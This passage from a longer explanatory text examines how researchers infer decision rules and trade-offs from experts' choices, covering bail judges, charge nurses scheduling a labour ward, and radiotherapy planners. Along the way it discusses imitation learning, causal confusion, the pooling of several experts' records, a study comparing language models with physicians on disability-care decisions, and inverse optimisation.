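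The severity of the crime affected bail indirectly, because both attorneys based their requests mainly on it. Unexpectedly, for four of five classes of crime, district attorneys asked for more bail when the defendant had strong or moderate local ties than when the ties were weak. Some of those averages come from only two or three defendants, but if the pattern is real, judges who followed the district attorney were setting higher bail for defendants with stronger ties, the opposite of what they had done on paper.

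The judges may have wanted to look fair to the student who brought them the paper cases. Or the real cases may have covered a different range, so Ebbesen and Konecni picked out 63 whose facts matched the paper ones. Again only the district attorney's request had a reliable effect. But this comparison is weaker than it sounds, because 63 cases were too few for the regression to distinguish an effect of ties from chance. When the defence had asked for release without bail, the fitted amounts still averaged about $2,800 for weak ties and $1,600 for strong ones, much as on paper.

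The judges may also not have been following the district attorney at all. Suppose a judge considers only how serious the offence really was and ignores both attorneys. The district attorney's request reflects that seriousness with a small error, and the researchers' code, which sorts every crime into one of seven categories, reflects it with a larger one. If true seriousness has a variance of 1 and the two errors have variances of 0.25 and 1, a regression of the judge's decisions on both measures gives the request a weight of 0.67 and the code 0.17. The judge would appear to follow the district attorney's request closely despite ignoring it. Requests and decisions could also match because district attorneys ask for what they expect a judge to grant.

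In a later review, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985, *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*) concluded that decision makers in the courts often follow simple policies based on few factors while believing they follow different ones. The San Diego hearings fit that description, but they fit almost as well with the explanation that judges and attorneys simply agree.

### The matching heuristic

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two explicit rules on bail decisions from two London courts. The simpler was the *matching heuristic*, which checks cues one at a time and stops at the first that points to a punitive decision. For bail, punitive means custody or release with conditions, and the alternative is unconditional release. The researcher builds the rule from one part of the records and tests it on the rest:

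1. Turn each cue into a yes-or-no fact and find its *critical value*, the one that goes with punitive decisions. For a cue such as the prosecution's request, this might be "opposes unconditional bail".
2. Rank the cues by the share of cases with the critical value in which the court was punitive.
3. Choose k, the largest number of cues the rule may check, by trying every number and keeping the one that predicts best.
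4. For a new case, check the top-ranked cue. If it has its critical value, predict a punitive decision and stop. If not, check the next cue.
5. If none of the k cues has its critical value, predict unconditional release.

When k = 1, the rule uses only one cue. With a larger k, it is still non-compensatory, because nothing in the defendant's favour can offset a critical value.

The rival rule used all the cues, weighting each by the share of punitive decisions among cases where that cue had its critical value. It added up the weights of the critical values present in a case and predicted a punitive decision if the total reached the average total for the cases used to build the rule.

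Suppose courts were punitive in 90% of cases where the prosecution opposed unconditional bail, 80% where an earlier bench had refused it, and 60% where the offence was serious, and that defendants' totals under the weighted rule average 1.2. If the prosecution's objection is the only factor against a defendant, the matching heuristic with k = 1 predicts a punitive decision, while the weighted rule predicts release because 0.9 is below 1.2. If a defendant has a serious charge and an earlier refusal but the prosecution does not object, the heuristic predicts release, while the weighted rule predicts a punitive decision because the total is 1.4.

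The heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts. Dhami described the magistrates as "passing the buck" because they relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If that is right, the magistrates' policy did not reflect the other criteria even indirectly, whereas the San Diego judges' policy may have done so through the attorneys' requests.

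Dhami's work also gives an idea of how well any model could do. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* describes a study in which more than 80 magistrates from 44 courts decided 27 invented cases, followed by seven duplicates with only the name changed. About a third made the same decision both times on all seven. If every magistrate had the same chance of repeating each decision, independently of the others, that chance would have to be about 85% for a third of them to repeat all seven. Because magistrates surely differ, the true average is probably somewhat lower. A model is therefore unlikely to match one magistrate's decisions much more than 85% of the time on cases like these.

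### What regression researchers objected to

The psychologist Arndt Bröder pointed out that the comparison was uneven when Dhami first ran it with Peter Ayton in 2001, because the number of cues could vary for the heuristic but the weighted rule had to use all of them. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) describes a further disadvantage in how the rule weights cues. Suppose courts are punitive in 75% of cases with one value of a cue and 70% with the other. That cue gets a weight of 0.75 although it hardly affects the decision. A cue that raises the rate from 30% to 50% gets only 0.50, although its effect is four times as large.

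The matching heuristic can also be written as a weighted sum. It predicts a punitive decision whenever at least one of its k cues has its critical value. A weighted sum makes the same predictions if each of those cues has a weight of 1, every other cue has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1. A weighted rule whose weights and threshold were fitted to the records would therefore match them at least as well as the heuristic. The London result counts against one weighted rule whose weights and threshold came from a fixed formula, but magistrates may still weigh cues in some other way.

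Leiser and Schatzberg compared the two rules again on 639 traffic cases decided by two judges in a large Israeli town. They allowed the number of cues to vary in both rules and tried several ways of ranking and weighting them. The best weighted rule performed very slightly better than the best heuristic, but the difference could be due to chance. The heuristic used 1.7 cues on average, while the weighted rule used between 6 and 9. When they built the heuristic Dhami's way and gave the weighted rule better weights, the weighted rule performed clearly better.

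Neither rule predicted well. The researchers split the punishments at the median, so guessing would be right half the time, and the versions of the heuristic they tried were right in about 57% to 61% of new cases. The two rules tied, but both were wrong in roughly four out of ten decisions, so the result is weak support for either. Part of the problem may be the measure of punishment, which gave fines, licence suspensions and prison terms equal weight because the researchers could not find out how the judges weighed them.

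Judge A punished Jewish defendants severely in 45% of cases when they came to court and 49% when they stayed away. For Arab defendants, the figures were 46% and 89%, though the 89% comes from about 28 cases. Both rules missed this pattern in their basic form. Only the combination of ethnicity and absence explains it, so a sum of separate weights would spread the effect to defendants it did not apply to. The researchers had to add the combination to the rules as a separate cue. A model that learned this cue would copy Judge A more accurately, but it would also discriminate more.

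Correlated cues and small samples make it even harder to tell the rules apart. As on the waiting list, a one-criterion rule can look like a two-criterion policy when the criteria mostly agree. With few cases, a one-cue rule can predict new decisions better than a weighted rule even when the judge weighed every cue, because it has fewer weights to estimate. Conversely, a judge who looks only at the prosecution's request will seem to balance several cues if the researchers record that request inaccurately, because other cues that correlate with it will get some of its weight.

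### Data that could tell the rules apart

Cases in which the cues conflict would help more than further ordinary hearings. For example, a prosecutor might oppose release for a defendant with a minor charge, a steady job and no record. If judges stay punitive however many mitigating facts the researcher adds, a single cue determines their decisions. But researchers would have to write most of these cases, and the San Diego judges show that judges may behave differently in the courtroom than on paper.

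Researchers could combine the two settings by asking judges to write down a provisional bail figure before hearing the attorneys, then set bail as usual. A judge who follows the district attorney would change the figure to match the district attorney's request, whatever it was at first, while a judge who merely agrees with the district attorney would have little reason to change it.

Decision times can also help show which method a judge uses. Under the matching heuristic, a judge should decide quickly when the first cue settles the case, and the remaining facts should not affect the time taken. A judge who weighs everything should slow down when the facts conflict. Scholten and colleagues note that most studies of this kind have neglected response times. They also summarise Bröder's laboratory experiments, in which the majority of participants stopped at one cue only when looking up cues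 was costly, the cues appeared one after another and participants got feedback. In the other settings he tested, most people weighed the cues and added them up.

Courts only partly match these conditions. Facts come out one at a time and hearings are short, which favours simple rules. But Leiser and Schatzberg point out that traffic judges seldom learn whether a sentence was right and have no clear standard for judging it. Laboratory results do not show which of these features matters more for a judge with 20 years on the bench.

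### An algorithm trained on what defendants did

Unlike the research discussed so far, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines how well judges decide rather than how they decide. It uses New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge had to rule on release before trial. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) likewise describe the New York decision as a prediction of who will miss court.

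The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear. It used *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Because the researchers designed it around the single criterion of failure to appear, it was not meant to copy the judges' trade-off.

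Testing the algorithm was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. But New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes. The algorithm then selected the riskiest of them to jail until the share jailed matched that of the stricter judges. Fewer of the remaining defendants failed to appear in court than of those the stricter judges released.

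A broader simulation, which needed assumptions about the jailed defendants, estimated that failures to appear could fall by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or that the number of people jailed could fall by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

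The researchers also fitted a model to the judges' own release decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. Jailing the people whom this "predicted judge" was most likely to jail gave better results than the real judges achieved, but worse results than the algorithm trained on outcomes. Judges in court see things that the files leave out, such as a defendant's manner or family in the gallery, but whatever made them depart from their usual policy seems, on balance, to have made their predictions worse. The judges also seem to have misjudged risk in their usual policy, since applying it consistently achieved only part of the algorithm's improvement.

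That conclusion holds only if failing to appear is what judges care about. The judge may be pursuing goals that the algorithm's score leaves out, a problem Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call *omitted payoffs*. For example, a judge may correctly predict that a defendant is risky but release her because three children depend on her. The algorithm would count this as an error. The researchers checked several other goals and found that the algorithm could also reduce rearrests, including for violent crimes, while jailing a smaller share of minority defendants. These checks were limited to what the records contain, so they provide little evidence about lost jobs or children left without a parent, which the algorithm did not score.

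### Mistakes and other aims

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, devised a test for telling a judge's mistakes from the judge's aims and applied it to the same New York decisions. The researcher first lists the characteristics that may affect what a judge values, such as the defendant's age and race, and then compares only defendants who share them. Suppose a judge releases one group of whom 40% then miss court, and jails people from another group of whom at most 25% would have done so. The upper limit for the jailed group comes from more lenient judges, who released similar people. Because the two groups are alike in age and race, the judge's views on those characteristics can't explain jailing the safer group, so the judge must have misjudged the risk.

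*Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, a Courthouse News article on the 2024 paper, reports that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes by this test. The figure is a share of judges and does not measure accuracy, but the article took it to mean that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. The Jerusalem Post gives at least 32% for a test that also covers whether defendants could pay the bail set.

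The result depends on which characteristics are on the list. If a judge cares about dependants and the list omits them, two groups that look alike may differ in whether they have dependants, and the judge's deliberate choice will be misclassified as a mistake. Adding more characteristics protects against this but leaves fewer comparable defendants, so real mistakes become harder to detect. The statistics cannot establish which considerations a judge might have, so someone still has to specify them.

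A court should not want a model to learn some of these considerations. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants in New York. Two-thirds of the difference in release rates remained after allowing for risk. The paper found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a guide to risk. A model trained to match those decisions would be rewarded for reproducing the disparity.

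Designers of a model that learns from staff have to decide what it should copy before they can ask how accurately it does so. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms often predict what people do when their designers hope to learn what people would decide on reflection. For example, an algorithm meant to automate a radiologist's considered judgment may instead predict the radiologist's quick diagnoses. The San Diego judges are a harder case because it is unclear which of their decisions reflect considered judgment. A model trained on their hearings would learn to repeat the district attorney's request, while one trained on their paper cases would learn to look at local ties. The policy in the paper cases may be what the judges believed in when they had time to think, or it may be what they wanted a visitor to see.

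### Disability boards and language models

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experts and language models can narrow the same judgment in similar ways. In Poland, local boards decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care from someone else, which can determine whether a parent is able to give up work to provide it. The rules refer to a person's "basic life needs" without saying exactly what those are. In the study, 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were given invented descriptions of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Each assessor rated how well the person functioned on a scale from 1 to 5, then said whether the person needed such care.

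Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but psychologists granted support in 5.35 of ten cases on average and physicians in 3.67. Interviews suggested that this was because most physicians took basic needs to mean eating, dressing, walking and other self-care, while most psychologists also counted emotional, social and communication needs. The models granted support in 3.57 cases on average, and most defined basic needs as the physicians did. Only two mentioned psychological or social needs, mainly in terms of staying safe or asking for essentials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition but did not grant support more often, so its stated policy, like the rheumatologists', was a poor guide to its decisions.

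The models' average is close to the physicians', but the resemblance is uncertain because each expert judged ten cases and each model judged 20 in every run. If the models' 3.57 is a count out of 20, they granted support only about half as often as the physicians did. The models also received no examples of the experts' decisions and were not told to judge as a psychologist would, so the study tested their default judgments rather than how well they could learn either profession's view.

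Wodziński and colleagues also report that ratings of functioning were unrelated to support decisions, among both experts and models, and call this inconsistency. Their analysis appears to compare each assessor's overall ratings with the number of times that assessor granted support. But two assessors could each grant support to exactly the people they had rated lowest and still differ in their totals, because one used a higher cutoff. Testing whether functioning affects the decision would require comparing cases judged by the same assessor. Estimating how much weight assessors give to self-care and communication would also require descriptions in which one is poor and the other good.

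## Hospital charge nurses: learning to schedule by imitation

A nurse who gives away the last free bed on a ward limits every later decision of the shift, whereas one bail decision has little effect on the next. In the mid-2010s, researchers from MIT and a Boston hospital trained a model on simulated shifts run by experienced nurses, and hospital staff accepted almost nine in ten of its highest-ranked recommendations. The researchers did not measure whether the model weighed the nurses' goals as the nurses did. Later work has shown that models of this kind can fit their training records well and still get the trade-off wrong.

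### The work of a charge nurse

On a labour ward, the charge nurse (also called a resource nurse) assigns each patient a room and a nurse. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang et al., 2018) describes a busy ward with about 20 patients, 20 rooms and ten nurses. A nurse can usually care for two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. The charge nurse can also call in extra staff, postpone a planned induction or caesarean, or take on patients personally.

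The goals conflict because beds and nurses are scarce. A patient with severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, may need a nurse to herself, which leaves fewer nurses for everyone else. Keeping a room free for emergencies makes someone in early labour wait. Fairness among the staff matters too. One physician told the researchers that in some hospitals junior nurses got the next patient while senior nurses could stay with one patient.

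The balance also seems to shift during the day. In *Association Between Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management* (Molina, Gombolay and colleagues, 2017), 13 charge nurses ran 17 shifts in a computer simulation of the Boston ward. They had a median of 13.5 years in the role and were told only to decide as they would at work. The odds that they would delay admitting a patient in early labour by sending her off to walk rose by 47% with each additional patient on the ward. For each additional person in the waiting room, a patient who needed a caesarean reached the operating room 14 minutes later. Some of that delay may have occurred because no room or nurse was free, and the analysis did not adjust for how ill each patient was.

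### Copying decisions or inferring goals

*Imitation learning* means training a model to act as recorded experts acted in the same situations. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains a policy π to predict the expert's action a from the situation s, by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over all the records. Policy capturing does much the same, using a regression as the policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that such a model is not generally meant to outperform its expert.

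Cloning is less reliable when each decision affects later ones, because the records contain only situations that the nurses' own decisions led to. A model that fills the ward too early may face a shortage that the nurses always avoided, and the records contain no example of what to do. A common remedy, called DAgger, is to let the model make decisions, collect the situations that result, and ask the expert what to do in each.

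*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead tries to infer the goals behind the decisions. It looks for a *reward function*, a formula that scores situations or actions, under which the expert's behaviour would be the best possible. If the formula is a weighted sum of criteria, the weights are the trade-off. (Inverse optimisation, which researchers have used on radiotherapy plans, has a similar aim.) In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) decided against inverse reinforcement learning, although it is the obvious method for recovering a charge nurse's priorities.

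Their main reason was the amount of computation. The classic algorithm has to work out the best policy under each candidate reward function it tests, and it tests many. The researchers estimated that searching every possible schedule for a 12-hour shift on the ward would take more than 2^1,000,000 steps in the worst case. The method also needs a model of how patients arrive and progress, and it usually assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one. That assumption fails when a task must start a certain time after another has finished.

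The researchers avoided these problems by copying decisions directly, but they gave up the explicit weights that a reward function would have provided. To learn how much waiting time offsets a given difference in urgency, they would have to vary the cases and observe how the copied policy's decisions change.

### Turning choices into comparisons

Their method, *apprenticeship scheduling*, compares each task the expert chose with the tasks the expert passed over at that moment. Suppose a charge nurse can admit one of three patients. Patient 1 has an urgency of 2 and has waited 40 minutes, Patient 2 has an urgency of 1 and has waited 90, and Patient 3 has an urgency of 2 and has waited 10. The nurse admits Patient 1. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

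1. Subtract the cues of each rejected patient from those of the chosen one. This gives +1 urgency and −50 minutes against Patient 2, and 0 urgency and +30 minutes against Patient 3. Label both differences "preferred".
2. Reverse the signs and label the results "not preferred". Patients 2 and 3 yield no comparison with each other, because the choice does not reveal whom the nurse would have admitted next.
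3. Train a classifier on all such differences to predict which of two options the expert would prefer.
4. For a new decision, compare every option with every other and pick the one that wins most often.
5. Use a second classifier to predict whether the expert would act now or wait.

The comparison with Patient 2 shows the trade-off, since one step of urgency outweighed 50 minutes of waiting. The comparison with Patient 3 shows only that waiting time counts when urgency is equal. If most of the recorded choices are like the second, the classifier can predict them well without learning how much waiting time offsets one step of urgency.

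Subtraction also removes anything that all the options share, such as the number of patients on the ward. The general method adds these facts back as separate inputs. But the robot study's description of its ward model lists only the type of patient, the type of bed, whether the bed is occupied, and how many patients the nurse already has. The charge nurses in the simulation appeared to change their priorities as the ward filled up, and if that list is complete, the model could not have learned to do the same.

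The best-performing classifier was a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, usually to one cue at a time. A tree can easily represent a rule in which urgency alone decides, or different rules for different conditions, but it needs many tests to approximate a constant trade-off between urgency and waiting time. With few records, training may stop after one or two tests, and the tree will then use one criterion where the nurse balanced several.

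### Tests of the scheduler

Gombolay and his colleagues first tried the method on an artificial expert that assigned 20 tasks to two workers. The expert switched between three rules, depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the main bottleneck. The tree picked the right task up to 95% of the time and recognised 96% of the moments when the expert scheduled nothing. After tuning, it averaged at least 90% on both measures with only 15 training schedules, even when the expert made 20% of its decisions at random. Two of the three rules combined several criteria with known weights, so the researchers could have checked whether the tree reproduced those weights, but they reported only how often it was right.

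They also trained a model on a missile-defence game, where it beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios. Some of its advantage probably came from the choice of examples, because it learned only from games in which the player stopped every missile, while the human average included failures.

Seven charge nurses spent two and a half hours in total on the ward simulation, which covered 60 simulated hours and 3,013 decisions. The trained model then advised other staff as they ran simulated shifts. When a patient arrived, it suggested a room and a nurse, and the participant accepted or rejected the suggestion. In some trials it suggested the option it ranked highest. In others, by design, it gave bad advice, either the option it ranked lowest overall or the one it ranked lowest among the feasible options. The robot study, which expanded a 2016 experiment from 17 participants to 24, also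 compared advice from a small humanoid robot with advice from a computer.

| Participants | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nurses | 114 of 129 (88.4%) | 112 of 127 (88.2%) |
| 24 nurses and physicians, advised by the robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 178 of 204 (87.3%) |
| The same 24, advised by the computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 193 of 214 (90.2%) |

The rows are not independent, because the scheduling paper reused data from the earlier version of the robot study. The researchers also took the robot to the real ward for three hours. It answered seven of ten questions from three staff members and failed on the other three questions because of background noise.

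### What acceptance measures

Gombolay, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that staff can accept poor advice, and they had obstetric specialists review the learned policy as a further check. Acceptance is also a looser standard than agreement. If four beds would suit a patient, a nurse may accept any of them, but the model agrees with her only if it recommends the one she would have picked.

Earlier advice also influenced the answers. After two trials of bad advice, participants accepted 82% of the computer's good advice in the third trial and 92.5% in the fourth. Both trials used the same model, so part of the difference probably reflects how much staff trusted it.

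The rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the published rates combine bad advice that was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied room, with advice that was feasible but poor. The paper's example of poor but feasible advice is to give a new patient to a nurse who already has patients, while its example of good advice is to choose a nurse who has none. A rule based only on workload would get that right. The researchers did not test such a rule, so there is no baseline for the 88%. They also expected charge nurses to disagree with one another but did not measure how often, so it is unclear how high a score was achievable. Nor did they separately score cases in which, for example, the least busy nurse was the wrong one for the patient.

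Some of the rejected advice did reveal a criterion missing from the model. One room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, which made it the better choice for patients with heart problems. The researchers learned this from the nurses only after testing had begun, so the model had no information about the equipment.

### Cues that accompany a decision without causing it

An imitator can also go wrong by having too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model does not brake for a pedestrian. A model trained with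 the dashboard hidden has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

In a driving simulation whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint, one model was given the car's recent path and another was not. The first better predicted human driving in recordings not used in training, but when the models drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions. The likely reason is that a car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

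Ward records offer similar shortcuts. A charge nurse who has just put off three admissions will probably put off the next, because the ward is still full. A model given the earlier decisions could learn to repeat them and keep putting off admissions after beds become free. Its decisions would closely match the nurse's on recorded shifts while giving little weight to urgency or waiting time. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works in those records too.

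With n cues, there are 2^n possible sets of cues that could influence the expert. As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network with random sets of cues hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible set. They then find the situations in which these policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do. If no expert is available, they run the policies and keep the one that earns the highest reward. Choosing by reward is of little use for learning a trade-off, because someone must first decide how much each criterion counts before a shift on the ward can be scored.

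Models can also learn to rely on irrelevant cues when people compare outcomes instead of demonstrating the task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes three robot tasks in which models learned a reward from people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The rewards relied on such cues even with large numbers of comparisons.

### Two nurses, one model

The Boston researchers pooled the decisions of seven charge nurses. If the nurses weighed the criteria differently, pooling could produce a policy that none of them followed.

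Suppose Nurse A cares most about being ready for an emergency caesarean, and Nurse B about not keeping other patients waiting. On every shift, each decides whether to hold a nurse in reserve, which makes a patient in early labour wait, and whether to keep an operating room free, which postpones a planned caesarean. An emergency operation can start at once only if both the nurse and the room are available. Nurse A always does both, and Nurse B always does neither. The record of each decision does not include the other decision.

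If A and B supply equal numbers of records, a model that copies them in proportion, treating each decision separately, holds a nurse back on half of shifts and keeps a room free on half, but does both on only a quarter. If A instead supplies 60% of the records about staff and B supplies 60% of those about rooms, a model that always makes the more common choice will always hold a nurse back and never keep a room free.

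| Policy | Shifts ready for an emergency | Patients delayed per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 100% | 2 |
| Nurse B | 0% | 0 |
| A and B on alternate shifts | 50% | 1 |
| Pooled model, choices in proportion | 25% | 1 |
| Pooled model, most common choice | 0% | 1 |

Alternating between the two nurses' policies would delay as many patients as the proportional model but leave the ward ready twice as often. The model that makes the most common choice delays a patient on every shift, while Nurse B's policy delays fewer patients and leaves the ward ready at least as often. Because the model agrees with each nurse on half of the decisions, it could be mistaken for a compromise.

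Adding the missing information would solve this example but not the general problem. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) studied experts who are each *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would do better on one objective without doing worse on another. They proved that cloning the experts' pooled records can produce a policy that another policy beats on every objective by a fixed margin, even when the model sees the full state and has unlimited data.

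In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) from Gombolay's group point out that some drivers overtake on the left and others on the right, and that the average of the two is to drive into the car ahead. Their model learns a few numbers for each demonstrator along with the rules that everyone shares. On artificial schedulers with different priorities, the original pooled method predicted 45.5% of decisions correctly and the personalised one 96.1%. The gap was smaller on a taxi task built from 70 strategies collected from people, where the methods scored 75.9% and 88.2%. The artificial schedulers had randomly generated priorities, so they may differ from one another more than charge nurses do.

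### Separating shared practice from personal priorities

Training a separate model for each nurse avoids the pooling problem but wastes data, because nurses presumably agree on most situations. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm finds the situations in which the records show experts acting differently. It then trains one policy per expert, using everyone's records for the undisputed situations and only that expert's own records for the rest. Their guarantee limits how far each policy can fall short of Pareto-optimal:

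shortfall ≤ k · (C·S/N + D/n)

Here S is the number of situations on which all the experts agree, and D is the number on which they differ. N is the number of records from all the experts, and n is the number from this expert. The constant k depends on how much weight later consequences get. C measures how well the pooled records cover the situations this expert meets, and equals 1 if all the experts meet the shared situations equally often.

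Suppose seven nurses each supply 430 decisions, about the average in the Boston data, covering 1,000 situations, 50 of which are in dispute. With C = 1, the bracket is 950/3,010 + 50/430, or about 0.43. For a policy learned from one nurse's records alone, it would be 1,000/430, or about 2.33. If the other nurses never face the situations she does, C rises to N/n and the advantage of pooling their records disappears.

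The guarantee assumes that the experts are Pareto-optimal, which real staff may not be. The Dutch surgical planners who gave earlier dates to frequent callers probably served no legitimate goal by doing so. The basic algorithm also assumes that an expert always acts the same way in the same situation, although the paper extends it to experts who vary. Under the basic algorithm, a single mistake can make experts appear to disagree. Suppose two nurses follow the same policy, make mistakes in 10% of decisions, and each meet a situation five times. The chance of at least one mistake in those ten decisions is about 65%, so the algorithm would find disagreement in most of the situations where the nurses share a policy.

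It also requires knowing who made each decision. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement and estimate explicit weights in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that all the experts obey the same hard constraints but weigh other criteria differently. On a ward, not using an occupied bed would be a constraint that no gain elsewhere could offset (non-compensatory), while workload and waiting time could be traded against each other according to preference (compensatory).

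The algorithm alternates between estimating which type of expert produced each sequence of actions and adjusting each type's weights to fit the sequences assigned to it. It also looks for states that no expert entered and marks one as forbidden if doing so makes the observed behaviour sufficiently more probable. Shah and colleagues tested it on a six-by-six grid with 20 unlabelled routes, half from a simulated traveller who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. The algorithm learned separate weights for the two travellers and correctly inferred that both had to avoid water.

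But the method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had crossed them. On a ward, a model could similarly mark a room as off limits because no patient in the records had needed it. The computation grows with the number of states and actions and the length of the sequence, and the Boston researchers avoided inverse reinforcement learning because of this difficulty. The test grid had 36 squares, far fewer than the possible arrangements of 20 patients, 20 rooms and ten nurses.

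## Radiotherapy planners: recovering hidden weights from finished plans

Recovering explicit weights is easier in radiotherapy than on a labour ward, where researchers avoided inverse reinforcement learning because of the computation it needed. A radiotherapy planner works out the whole treatment in advance, using software that finds the best plan for whatever weights the planner enters. Researchers can run that calculation backwards, solving for the weights that would have produced a finished plan. This method, called *inverse optimisation*, has produced usable plans for prostate cancer. However, it often can't identify which of many possible weights the planner had in mind, and doctors still tend to reject automated plans when the goals conflict most.

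### The planner's problem

Radiotherapy machines aim beams at a tumour from several directions, and the beams also pass through healthy tissue. In prostate cancer, the rectum and bladder lie so close to the prostate that giving it a full dose means giving them some dose too. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review, describes how planners usually work. The planner chooses a weight for each objective, of which there may be dozens, has the software minimise the weighted sum, inspects the result, and tries other weights if necessary.

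Suppose the software can produce five plans for one patient. Doses are in gray (Gy). The tumour shortfall is the part of the prescribed dose the tumour does not get, so lower is better in both dose columns.

| Plan | Tumour shortfall (Gy) | Rectum dose (Gy) | Best plan if 1 Gy of shortfall counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 44 | more than 4 Gy to the rectum |
| B | 2 | 36 | 3 to 4 Gy |
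| C | 4 | 30 | 1.5 to 3 Gy |
| D | 8 | 24 | less than 1.5 Gy |
| E | 6 | 36 | never |

Plan E is worse than Plan C for both the tumour and the rectum, so there is no reason to choose it. The other four plans are Pareto-optimal and form the *Pareto frontier*. Going from A to B spares the rectum 4 Gy for each 1 Gy the tumour loses, while going from C to D spares it only 1.5 Gy. Software can find the frontier, but someone has to choose which plan on it to use.

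### Solving for the weights

Inverse optimisation works as follows:

1. Assume that the planner's beam intensities, x, minimise θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θ_K·f_K(x). Each f measures how badly a plan does on one objective, and each θ is that objective's weight.
2. Insert the finished plan, x̂, and treat the weights as the unknowns. They can't be negative, and they must add up to 1, since doubling every weight would change nothing.
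3. Look for weights under which x̂ scores at least as well as every other feasible plan. For linear objectives, a mathematical result called duality replaces this huge set of comparisons with a manageable set of equations and inequalities.
4. If no weights pass, find the ones under which x̂ comes closest to being the best plan.
5. Run the planning software forwards with the recovered weights and compare the result with x̂.

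If the planner in the example chose Plan C, they must have treated 1 Gy of tumour shortfall as equal to somewhere between 1.5 and 3 Gy to the rectum. Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 fit that choice, but so do 0.70 and 0.30, and the plan alone can't show which pair is right. Plans for other patients would narrow the range if the planner always used the same weights.

No weights make plan E the best plan, so the closest fit depends on how closeness is measured. Minimising the difference between E's weighted score and the lowest available score gives weights of 0.75 for tumour shortfall and 0.25 for rectal dose, under which E scores 13.5 and the best plans 10.5. Minimising the ratio of the two scores gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40, under which E scores 18 and the best plans 14.4, a gap of 25% instead of 29%. For the same plan, a gray of tumour shortfall therefore counts as much as 3 Gy to the rectum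 by the first measure and 1.5 Gy by the second.

Researchers have used both kinds of measure on radiotherapy plans. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) applied several inverse models to the same past prostate treatments and found that the recovered weights differed between models. A weight recovered from a real plan therefore depends partly on the method used to recover it.

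### Prostate plans in Toronto

In *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy* (2014), Chan, Craig, Lee and Sharpe developed a method for recovering weights from plans that lie off the Pareto frontier and tested it on prostate treatments from a Toronto hospital. They could generate clinically acceptable treatments using the recovered weights and a few objectives, whereas planners had been using trial and error with many more settings.

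Weights from an old plan are useful for a new patient only if they can be adapted. *Predicting objective function weights from patient anatomy in prostate IMRT treatment planning*, published in 2013 by a Toronto group, adapted weights for 24 patients. Recovered weights for the bladder and rectum varied greatly between patients, while each femoral head (the top of the thigh bone) got about 1%. The researchers enlarged the target by 1 cm, measured how much of the rectum and bladder fell inside it, and used the ratio of the two overlaps to predict the rectum's weight, with the remaining weight going to the bladder.

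The researchers predicted each patient's weights from the other 23 patients. On average, the recovered weights were six times closer to these predictions than to the average weights for the whole group. Plans made with the predicted weights matched plans made with the recovered weights to within 5 percentage points on the main rectum and bladder measures. But the researchers' own software produced both sets of plans, so this result does not show how close either came to the treatment the patient received.

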